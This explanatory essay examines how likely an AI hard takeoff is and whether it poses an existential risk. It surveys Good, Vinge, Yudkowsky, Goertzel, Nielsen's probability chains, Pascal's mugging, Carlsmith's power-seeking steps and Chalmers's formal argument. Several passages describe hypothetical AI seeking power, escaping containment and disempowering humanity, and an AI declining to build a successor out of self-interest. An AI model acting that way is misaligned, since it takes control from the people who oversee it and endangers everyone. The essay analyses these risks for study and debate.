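# How likely a hard takeoff in AI is, and whether it is a credible existential risk

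## What a hard takeoff is and why it is called an existential risk

In a hard takeoff, artificial intelligence would go from about human level to far beyond it within weeks or less, too fast for people to respond. Writers also call this a fast takeoff or "foom". In a soft takeoff, the same change would take years or decades, giving people time to watch and react. The usual proposed mechanism for both is AI systems helping to build better ones. Nobody has observed either kind. The worry about a hard takeoff is that humanity would get only one attempt at handling machines much more capable than itself, and might not survive a failure.

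### Good's argument and Vinge's timetable

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument doesn't specify how fast this would happen, and it applies equally whether each machine takes ten years or an afternoon to design the next.

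The abstract of Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected it to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Although nobody built one in the twentieth century, Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. People could create it in computers or large networks, by joining people closely to machines, or by improving the human brain. He expected this intelligence to speed up technical progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale, and the human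 era to end soon afterwards. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the process started.

Vinge based his prediction of a runaway on an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. A machine that ran such simulations faster still might open a similar gap. The analogy makes a large jump conceivable but doesn't establish how fast it would happen. Vinge also described how the prediction could fail. If brains compute far more than most researchers believed, computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never begin.

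### Recursive self-improvement

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The phrase used to suggest one program editing itself, which is how Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the hard takeoff, described it. His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes an AI "rewriting its own cognitive algorithms" and compares the effect to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

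Recent definitions are wider. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts better training data and specialisation among many cooperating AI agents, as well as better code and designs. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can combine AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The philosopher Toby Ord goes furthest. His definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

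By this broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and the useful question is how strong the feedback loop is. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example of a weak loop. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster. If its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, the company saves 0.05% of its labour and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is almost no gain. The loop becomes strong near what Bostrom calls crossover, the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

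The software part of the loop is much faster than the rest, because a company can use a better algorithm on the next research problem almost immediately, while better chips depend on factories that take years to build. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that comes from better algorithms and methods, without more or better chips.

As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do part of their research. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, and Ord's paper, from August, mentions AI that runs experiments to improve other AI systems. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A start-up named Recursive advertises its purpose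 as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) says recursive self-improvement has gone from an old theory to Silicon Valley's newest technique, a change so jarring "as to defy belief". But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026) describes a field still divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

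### Three speeds

Much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from people using the same word for different speeds. Suppose a set of advances would take AI researchers five years at their old pace.

- **A doubled pace.** The advances take two and a half years. Companies and their rivals would feel the difference, but a legislature could still hold hearings and pass a law in the meantime.
- **Years of progress in months.** The advances take, say, six months, which is ten times the old pace. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of this size or greater.
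- **A takeoff within weeks or less.** The advances take two weeks, about 130 times the old pace, and they carry AI from about human level to far beyond it. This is the hard takeoff, the fastest form of an intelligence explosion.

Every hard takeoff is also an intelligence explosion, so a hard takeoff is at most as likely as an intelligence explosion over the same period, and may be much less likely. A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not imply either one.

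Writers from 2008 to 2014 mostly meant a takeoff lasting weeks or less. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a rise over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. However, he allowed in *What I Think, If Not Why*, part of the same debate, that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. He based this on the speed of computers. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky considered this whole range narrow and saw nothing that would make a machine's progress settle at a pace comfortable for people. Hanson answered that if outsiders could detect a two-year takeoff after one year, they would have a year left to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that projects have kept secrets for two years before. The time available to respond therefore depends on when people notice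 the takeoff as well as on how fast the machine improves.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out time bands for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

| Takeoff | Duration |
|---|---|
| Fast | minutes to days |
| Moderate | months or years |
| Slow | decades or centuries |

Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but those two categories range from minutes to years. His categories also leave a gap, since a takeoff lasting three weeks fits none of them. Other writers draw the lines in different places. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, uses "hard" for a takeoff lasting "minutes, days, or months", so a six-month takeoff is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

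By 2025 and 2026, the usual meaning had shifted towards a takeoff lasting months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines the explosion as acceleration that squeezes years of advances "into months or less". The meaning probably changed because people now study research departments with large staffs and fixed stocks of chips, whereas earlier writers often pictured a single program. Some definitions give no duration. The one in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* requires AI that builds better AI, faster each time, with exponential growth in capabilities. An expert's 40% estimate for such an explosion therefore can't be read as an estimate for a takeoff within weeks.

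### Why speed turns it into an existential risk

The term existential risk comes from Bostrom's (2002) *Existential Risks*, which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. It reserved the term for those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom would, however, count a future in which people survived forever under conditions that closed off everything better.

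Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes a "badly programmed superintelligence". Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. For this to happen, the machine must have both a goal that conflicts with human survival and the power to act on it.

Neither requires speed, but speed matters because it makes it harder to learn by trial and error. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and nuclear reactors that way, as Bostrom observes, but it cannot work against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. A soft takeoff leaves some room for trial and error, because flawed systems of middling ability do limited damage and their makers can correct the next version. Ord argues that larger jumps between one system and the next would remove that chance and also widen the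 leading system's advantage over a rival only a few months behind. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the point to institutions, which would have to make decisions much faster than they were designed to.

A hard takeoff could end well, and an existential catastrophe could follow from a slow takeoff or have nothing to do with AI. A danger that people can describe in detail may also be improbable, which is the core of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection to the more confident warnings.

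### What a probability of a hard takeoff means

There is no record of past hard takeoffs from which to calculate a frequency, so a probability for one has to be a degree of belief, like the 70% chance someone might give that a friend will accept a job abroad. By contrast, a commuter whose train ran late on 30 of the last 200 mornings can use that frequency to put the chance of a late train tomorrow at 15%.

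Degrees of belief depend on evidence, but they describe what people know as well as what the world is like. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the test did carry a risk given what anyone knew that day. In the same way, 10% could be a sensible figure for a hard takeoff in 2026 even if later science shows that one was never possible.

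A conditional probability is the chance of one event, B, given that another, A, has happened, and is written P(B|A). Suppose the commuter has a 60% chance of missing a connection when the train is late, and no chance otherwise. If the train has a 15% chance of being late tomorrow, the chance of missing the connection is 15% of 60%, or 9%. Quoting the 60% without the condition overstates the problem almost sevenfold, and it is easy to make the same mistake with a figure for catastrophe *given* a hard takeoff.

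Vinge's sequence has this structure. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, broke it into three events: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years (A), those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until they far exceed people (B), and the world changes beyond recognition (C). Since C needs B and B needs A,

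P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B).

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put each of the first two factors anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the last from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and the high ends just over 70%. C is a transformation that might be good or bad, so neither number is a probability of catastrophe.

A commenter on Nielsen's essay suggested adding a step between B and C, which would lower the top of the range. Nielsen replied, correctly, that the algebra guarantees the same answer with or without the extra step. The commenter then pointed to a weakness in the method. Splitting the last step in two and giving each half the same "reasonable" range of 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the range for the whole step to between 0.04 and 0.81, though nothing about the world has changed. The total stays the same only if the person supplying the numbers raises them as the steps get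 smaller, so people who pick a modest-looking number for every step will get a lower total by listing more steps.

How much to trust such numbers depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In a 1960 experiment that Nielsen cites, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. The experimenters could show that these people were badly calibrated because they had many words to check. A single forecast is much harder to judge. Good's "more probable than not" forecast for the twentieth century was wrong, but that doesn't by itself show he was badly calibrated, since well-calibrated people who say 60% are wrong four times in ten.

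When there is no record of an event, forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. A family estimating how long its new kitchen will take does better to ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took than to add up the builder's schedule. The estimate depends on which neighbours they ask, because kitchens in old houses overrun more than kitchens in new ones. The range of possible reference classes is much wider for AI. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and of industry, while Yudkowsky held that no past case is comparable to a mind able to redesign itself.

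## The case for asking how likely it is

A hard takeoff might be possible but too improbable to worry about. Goertzel raised this objection in 2010 against the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel had for a time held the title of director of research there, and the institute had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AI project.

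### Possible and likely

Goertzel's essay, which the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technologies, published on its website, attacks what he called the Scary Idea. On this view, anyone who builds advanced AI without a design proven safe in advance, or something close to that, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Goertzel had never seen the argument for it written down, so he put one together from four premises he kept meeting in discussions:

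1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything short of a provably friendly design will very probably end with a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

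He thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other three.

He considered a hard takeoff possible but said he didn't know how to estimate the odds with any high confidence. He thought it very unlikely before some AI system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He answered the objection that the Scary Idea might still be true by saying that showing something scary is possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that ...". He thought other dangers were more definite, and he worried a lot more about malicious people using early AI systems for mass destruction.

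Goertzel's plan depended on a judgement of likelihood too. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour and ethics, and let humanity use what they learned to decide what to do next. This is sensible unless a hard takeoff could start from an artificial toddler, in which case the experiment itself would be dangerous. So Goertzel could decline to give a probability for a hard takeoff in general, but he still had to believe that an early system was unlikely to start one.

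### The demand for numbers

After a few days or weeks of online argument about Goertzel's remark, Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). He asked the institute, or anyone else convinced of the Scary Idea, to state the probabilities behind it and explain where they came from. He wanted two questions treated separately: how likely an intelligence explosion was compared with gradual, controllable development, and how likely an AI was to be unfriendly. He also asked whether superior intelligence would be dangerous without an enabling technology such as advanced nanotechnology, and what harm slowing AI research might do. As one example of the kind of analysis he wanted, he cited an assessment of asteroid deflection by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok.

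Michael Vassar, who then led the institute, replied that in his professional opinion such a paper "wouldn't be useful", and invited Kruel to write it himself. Kruel said he lacked the education. Carl Shulman, another participant, offered to write up the rough calculations that motivated him, if he found the time. He also recalled that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI arrived by then, at about 20%. Multiplied together, these give roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe, counting takeoffs of any speed. The figures are second-hand, but they are the kind of answer Kruel was asking for.

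The commenter jimrandomh defended not giving estimates. He argued that nobody had data on these events or would have any until the danger had either passed or killed everyone. Intuitive estimates would be accurate to an order of magnitude at best, he said, and publishing them would only give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. XiXiDu replied that he wanted a formula with variables, so that readers could put in their own values and compare the result with other risks. He wasn't asking for probabilities that would survive peer review. He asked whether, without such a formula, people should be equally concerned about occultists trying to summon supernatural powers.

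Kruel made the stronger argument in this exchange. Even an estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude can distinguish one chance in ten from one in a million, which is most of what a donor or a government needs to know. But David Gerard, another commenter, pointed out that running a made-up number through a formula doesn't make it any less made up. Goertzel predicted that an honest calculation would give a spread of probabilities too wide to support either the Scary Idea or complacency.

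Later in the same discussion, Goertzel went further than he had in his essay. He strongly suspected that a hard takeoff would be "extremely likely" once an AI matched a smart computer scientist, unless its makers had given it goals that worked against it. He added that he had no really compelling argument for this, and he objected to treating a suspicion as an established result. He also had no strong sense of whether a takeoff from an apparently friendly AI would turn out well or badly.

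The institute had built part of Kruel's formula a year earlier. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented a web tool called The Uncertain Future, which asked users for separate probability distributions on matters such as how long computer chips would keep improving, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war would interrupt progress. It then combined the answers into a distribution of dates for human-level AI. Many users discovered that they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one. Two people who disagreed could also find out which input they disagreed about. The tool dealt with when AI would arrive, but Kruel mainly wanted to know what would happen afterwards.

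In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, reviewed a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the institute's work. He conceded that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in the institute's writing.

### Any imaginable disaster

Goertzel gave the example of an alien race that is watching the Earth and will eat people once they reach an IQ of 333. No proof can rule this out, and he thought nobody could meaningfully estimate the odds. He used the example to show that no AI design could be proven safe against everything, but it also shows why possibility alone is a useless guide to action. If a danger deserved attention just for being conceivable and terrible, the aliens would deserve as much as AI, and so would any variation on them, such as a race waiting for an IQ of 334.

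One reader of *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen's 2011 essay, worried that putting probabilities on poorly understood events would give a respectable probability to teacups in the sky, simply because nobody has enough information either way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had made the orbiting teapot famous as a claim that nobody can disprove and nobody should believe. Nielsen replied that a teacup orbiting the Earth is very unlikely, but more likely than one in a million, because astronauts take personal belongings with them and one might have packed a cup as a joke. He considered a teapot orbiting Saturn a worse bet than a lottery ticket, because very few spacecraft have gone there, their designers control weight tightly, and a teapot hidden on board would show up whenever the craft adjusted its position.

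We can give the Saturn teapot a low probability because we know how teapots get into space. Nobody has comparable knowledge of why self-improvement in machines must fail, so it is hard to justify an equally low probability for a hard takeoff. That lack of knowledge isn't evidence that a hard takeoff will happen. But unlike the aliens' IQ of 333, which is pure invention, a hard takeoff has a proposed mechanism whose parts people can examine and partly measure.

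The habit Goertzel complained about extends beyond internet forums. *The rise of the futurists* describes policymakers who tend to move from probabilistic to "possibilistic" thinking when they use fictional scenarios to think about AI and other new technologies.

### Small chances of very large losses

The obvious reply to Goertzel is that a danger needn't be likely to be worth preventing. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A commenter on *What I would like the SIAI to publish* applied this to an AI with a 99.9% chance of being safe. By this calculation, the remaining 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive is equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain.

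Another commenter used the same arithmetic to reply that if switching on the AI also has a 0.2% chance of saving humanity from some other disaster, leaving it off would lose twice as many expected lives as switching it on. Someone else objected that this treats the odds as fixed, when a few more years of safety work might improve them. All of these points are correct, and each depends on a probability. High stakes justify acting on a smaller probability, but someone still has to show that the probability is large enough.

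How likely a hard takeoff must be to justify an action depends on the action. One commenter thought research on making AI friendly was urgent if the probability was above "2% or so". That threshold seems reasonable for research, which costs little and does little harm if the fear turns out to be groundless. But if everyone stopped building advanced AI, we would lose the cures and the protection against other dangers that Goertzel expected from it, so a 2% chance may be far too low to justify a ban.

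### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes leads to absurd results when the probabilities get small enough. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in which a mugger without a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In the version retold in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, the mugger claims magic powers and promises an enormous reward the next day. Bostrom's Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and he considers twice as many happy days twice as good, with no upper limit.

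Suppose the contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The mugger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected gain of a thousand, so he hands over the wallet. If he had said one in a quintillion, the mugger would have added three zeros to the promise. Whatever tiny probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make up for it.

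Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong here. One problem is that no evidence distinguishes one chance in a quadrillion from one in a quintillion, though the second makes the promise a thousand times less valuable. People can check whether their 10% forecasts come true about a tenth of the time, but nobody will ever make enough one-in-a-quadrillion forecasts to check those. Pascal also has no reason to think the tiny chances all favour handing over his wallet, since a second stranger might make a better offer to people who kept theirs.

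The same thing happens with AI when the probabilities are small enough. Kruel suggested that excessive caution might itself be an existential risk, since a civilisation that delays its technology could meet a natural disaster before it is able to survive one. Someone who relies on minute probabilities of astronomical losses can use that argument to demand faster AI research, or the Scary Idea to demand that it stop, and has no way of choosing between them. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the mugging harder to dismiss by replacing the mugger's claims of magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

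No exact threshold makes a probability too small to act on, but ordinary life gives some guidance. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year. They also vote in national elections, where one ballot rarely has even a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for working on dangers to humanity's future with the case for voting.

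The chance that a disaster happens is different from the chance that one person's effort prevents it. The second can be tiny even when the first is large, just as a single vote is unlikely to decide even a close election. The first matters more for the world as a whole, or for a government able to change the odds. A one-in-500 chance of human extinction would be far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. It would justify a serious response for the sake of people now alive, without counting trillions of future lives.

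### What a reasonable person might believe

Nielsen had heard intelligent people call the whole idea nonsense. He pointed out that anyone who says so is asserting a very low probability, whether or not they state a number. He built his chain to find out what they would have to believe for the probability to be that low, and whether believing it was reasonable.

The three events in his chain were human-level computers within 100 years (A), runaway self-improvement (B) and a transformed world (C). Anyone who put A at 0.01 would need deep insight into how human thought works and how computers differ from it, which he didn't think anyone had. Anyone who put it at 0.99 would be ignoring the chance of an unknown bottleneck and the chance, at least a few percent, that civilisation suffers a major setback within the century. He set the bounds for B on similar grounds. He suggested narrower bounds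 for people with less extreme views, and these are in the middle rows of this table.

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(C given B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Lower moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Upper moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen thought the outer rows were extreme positions that would take considerable effort to defend. The lowest estimate is 0.2%, which he called unlikely but "edging into the realm of a serious possibility". A commenter argued that the last factor should be at least 0.5, because machines far more capable than people would surely change the world. Nielsen found this very plausible and said he had been trying to be conservative. This change raises the lowest estimate to 0.5%.

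C could turn out well, so none of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. B is closer to a hard takeoff, and its probability is the product of the first two factors, which ranges from 1% to 81% with the wider bounds and from 4% to 64% with the moderate ones. B still isn't quite the same event, because it is defined only as the machines improving "rapidly", with no number of weeks or months.

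The bounds are also from 2011, when human-level AI seemed much more distant. Someone now certain that it will arrive within Nielsen's century would set P(A) to 1, and the range for B would become 10% to 90%, the range Nielsen started with to express how little he thought anyone knew. His method is an equally good argument against confident dismissal and confident prediction, but it doesn't show where between them the answer lies.

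### How a chain of probabilities goes wrong

The first trap, which Nielsen's commenter found, is that adding steps lowers the total probability unless each step gets a higher one. The increase needed is easy to underestimate. If A has a probability of at least 0.1 and someone divides it into three equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of at least 0.46. A sceptic who keeps using 0.1 as the minimum for each step ends up with a minimum of one in a thousand for A.

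Nielsen's answer was to combine the small steps and check whether the result is believable. Suppose a sceptic says that people may build human-level computers but then have to clear four further hurdles, such as letting them run freely, each with a probability of one half. The chance of clearing all four is one sixteenth, so the sceptic is claiming that if people build these machines, there is a more than 93% chance that they will keep them contained. Nielsen could think of virtually no important technology that had stayed contained for long. The commenter mentioned nuclear weapons as a partial exception, but agreed that the odds of containment were slim for most technology. The sceptic must therefore assign the hurdles probabilities higher than one half.

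A second mistake is to treat the steps as independent, when the same unknown fact can affect all of them. Suppose machine intelligence is either easy or hard to build, and we give each possibility 50% because nobody knows which is true. If it is easy, each of Nielsen's three steps has a 90% chance of following from the last. If it is hard, each has a 10% chance. The chance of all three steps is then about 36.5%. The first step has a 50% chance, but using 50% for the other two as well would give only 12.5% overall.

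But if the first step happens, that is evidence that machine intelligence is easy. The probability of "easy" rises from 50% to 90%, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. After the second step, the chance of the third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives about 36%, nearly three times the first answer. Both calculations use the same formula, but in the first, the person failed to imagine what they would believe after seeing the earlier steps happen.

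In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel raised a more general doubt about this kind of reasoning. He and Muehlhauser agreed that AI was a potential existential risk after either a slow or a hard takeoff, but disagreed about how much formal probability could contribute. One standard justification for probability theory assumes that a reasoner who reaches a conclusion by different routes will always give it the same probability. Goertzel said that only a mind with unlimited computing power could do this. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal which limited minds can approximate, and that science works as well as it does because it comes closer to the ideal than faith or tradition. The trouble with Nielsen's chain supports both of them. People do give different totals when they divide the same event differently, and Nielsen's check catches the error only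 because the totals ought to agree.

The chain may also leave out some routes to the outcome. Nielsen's equation holds only if C requires B. Another of his readers doubted that it does, because software of merely human intelligence could be copied without needing education and run faster than a person, which might be enough to transform the world. Suppose each factor in the chain is 0.5, so that the product is 12.5%. The chance of human-level AI without runaway improvement is then 25%. If the world is transformed in 30% of those cases, the total rises by 7.5 percentage points to 20%.

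Yudkowsky calls this group of errors the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplied to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were plainly correlated, so a candidate who had survived the first four was more likely to survive the rest than he had seemed at the start.

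Dividing events into steps is still useful despite the fallacy, because without the steps, people tend to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the probability. Rayhawk and colleagues cite psychological research showing that even experts put too much confidence in specific, easily pictured scenarios. A vivid story of an AI escaping from a laboratory and taking over the world can seem more probable than any one of the events it depends on, though it cannot be.

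### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain for AI catastrophe is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Unlike Nielsen's, it has a deadline of 2070, uses single numbers instead of ranges, and ends with a step that is explicitly an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
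|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
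| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six estimates is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the two 40% figures to 57% would double the product, even with the other four unchanged. Small disagreements about each step can produce large disagreements about the overall estimate, so criticism of that estimate isn't very informative unless it identifies which step is wrong.

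None of Carlsmith's steps requires the change to be fast, so his 5% includes disasters that unfold over decades. The probability of an existential catastrophe through power-seeking AI after a hard takeoff can therefore be no higher than his figure for the same period, and may be much lower. His figure leaves out catastrophes caused by people deliberately using AI for destruction, Goertzel's main worry, even if they follow a hard takeoff.

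A single figure also hides how unsure its author is about each step. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that this uncertainty matters at least as much as the central estimate, because when several steps must all come true, worlds with a very low risk outnumber worlds with a very high one. Suppose there are three steps, this time independent, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average risk is 12.5%, but the risk is below 1% in four of the eight possible combinations and 73% in one.

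Someone who has to decide now, without knowing which combination is real, should still act on 12.5%. But the spread makes it valuable to find out, because evidence that settled even one of the three steps would move the estimate to either 2.5% or 22.5%.

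## Arguments from principle and from past technology

Nielsen's step B, in which machines rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, has a large literature, most of which relies on reasoning rather than measurement. Philosophers and economists have argued over whether such a runaway increase makes sense and what would stop it, and a few researchers have searched history for similar events.

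### The argument premise by premise

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
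2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that would keep people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a soft takeoff.

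Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Most of the disagreement about takeoff now concerns the other two premises.

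The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Copying a brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. The premise would fail if human intelligence were at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of our ability to create it. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit such a limit.

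The third premise relies on Good's loop to get from AI+ to AI++. Its crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence. If the thesis holds, the forty-ninth machine reaches AI++. If returns instead diminish, as in an example Chalmers gives, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. The thesis has to hold for a few dozen generations of one kind of machine, but not forever or for every kind.

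Like Good's version, this argument doesn't fix a speed, so forty-nine generations could take half a century or seven weeks. Chalmers gets a short timescale by adding a separate idea, the speed explosion. If AI designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The series adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

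Chalmers combines this with a 10% gain in intelligence at each step. After six steps, with about 23 days left, the machines would be 64 times as fast as at the start and 77% more intelligent. The last three weeks would be extraordinary, but people would already have had almost four years since human-level AI to notice the trend. Even this extreme model produces a hard takeoff only if the takeoff is timed from near the end.

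The loop might also amplify one ability without amplifying the others that matter. Chalmers shows that the argument can start from any skill that improves the ability to create more of the same skill, even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. Programming is an obvious candidate. But runaway gains in programming would bring similar gains in science, persuasion or warfare only if those abilities improve along with it. Chalmers suspected that enough of them would, but called the question open.

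Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to go ahead. An AI+ might realise that building a successor was against its own interests. When he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States wouldn't impose one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

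### Whether each gain is harder than the last

Chalmers had little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He pointed to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who he thought was only somewhat better at design than an average person. Yet Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes two good objections to this. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay proportional over a long process. The example also depends on equating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. In *The Singularity: A Reply*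 (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

Thorstad expects diminishing returns mainly because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, much as people fishing a pond without restocking it catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose eighteenfold. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years.

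AI research has used up some easy gains too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers can make each of these discoveries only once. Thorstad points out that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't bring back the easy gains, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

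He also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now about 8 billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off.

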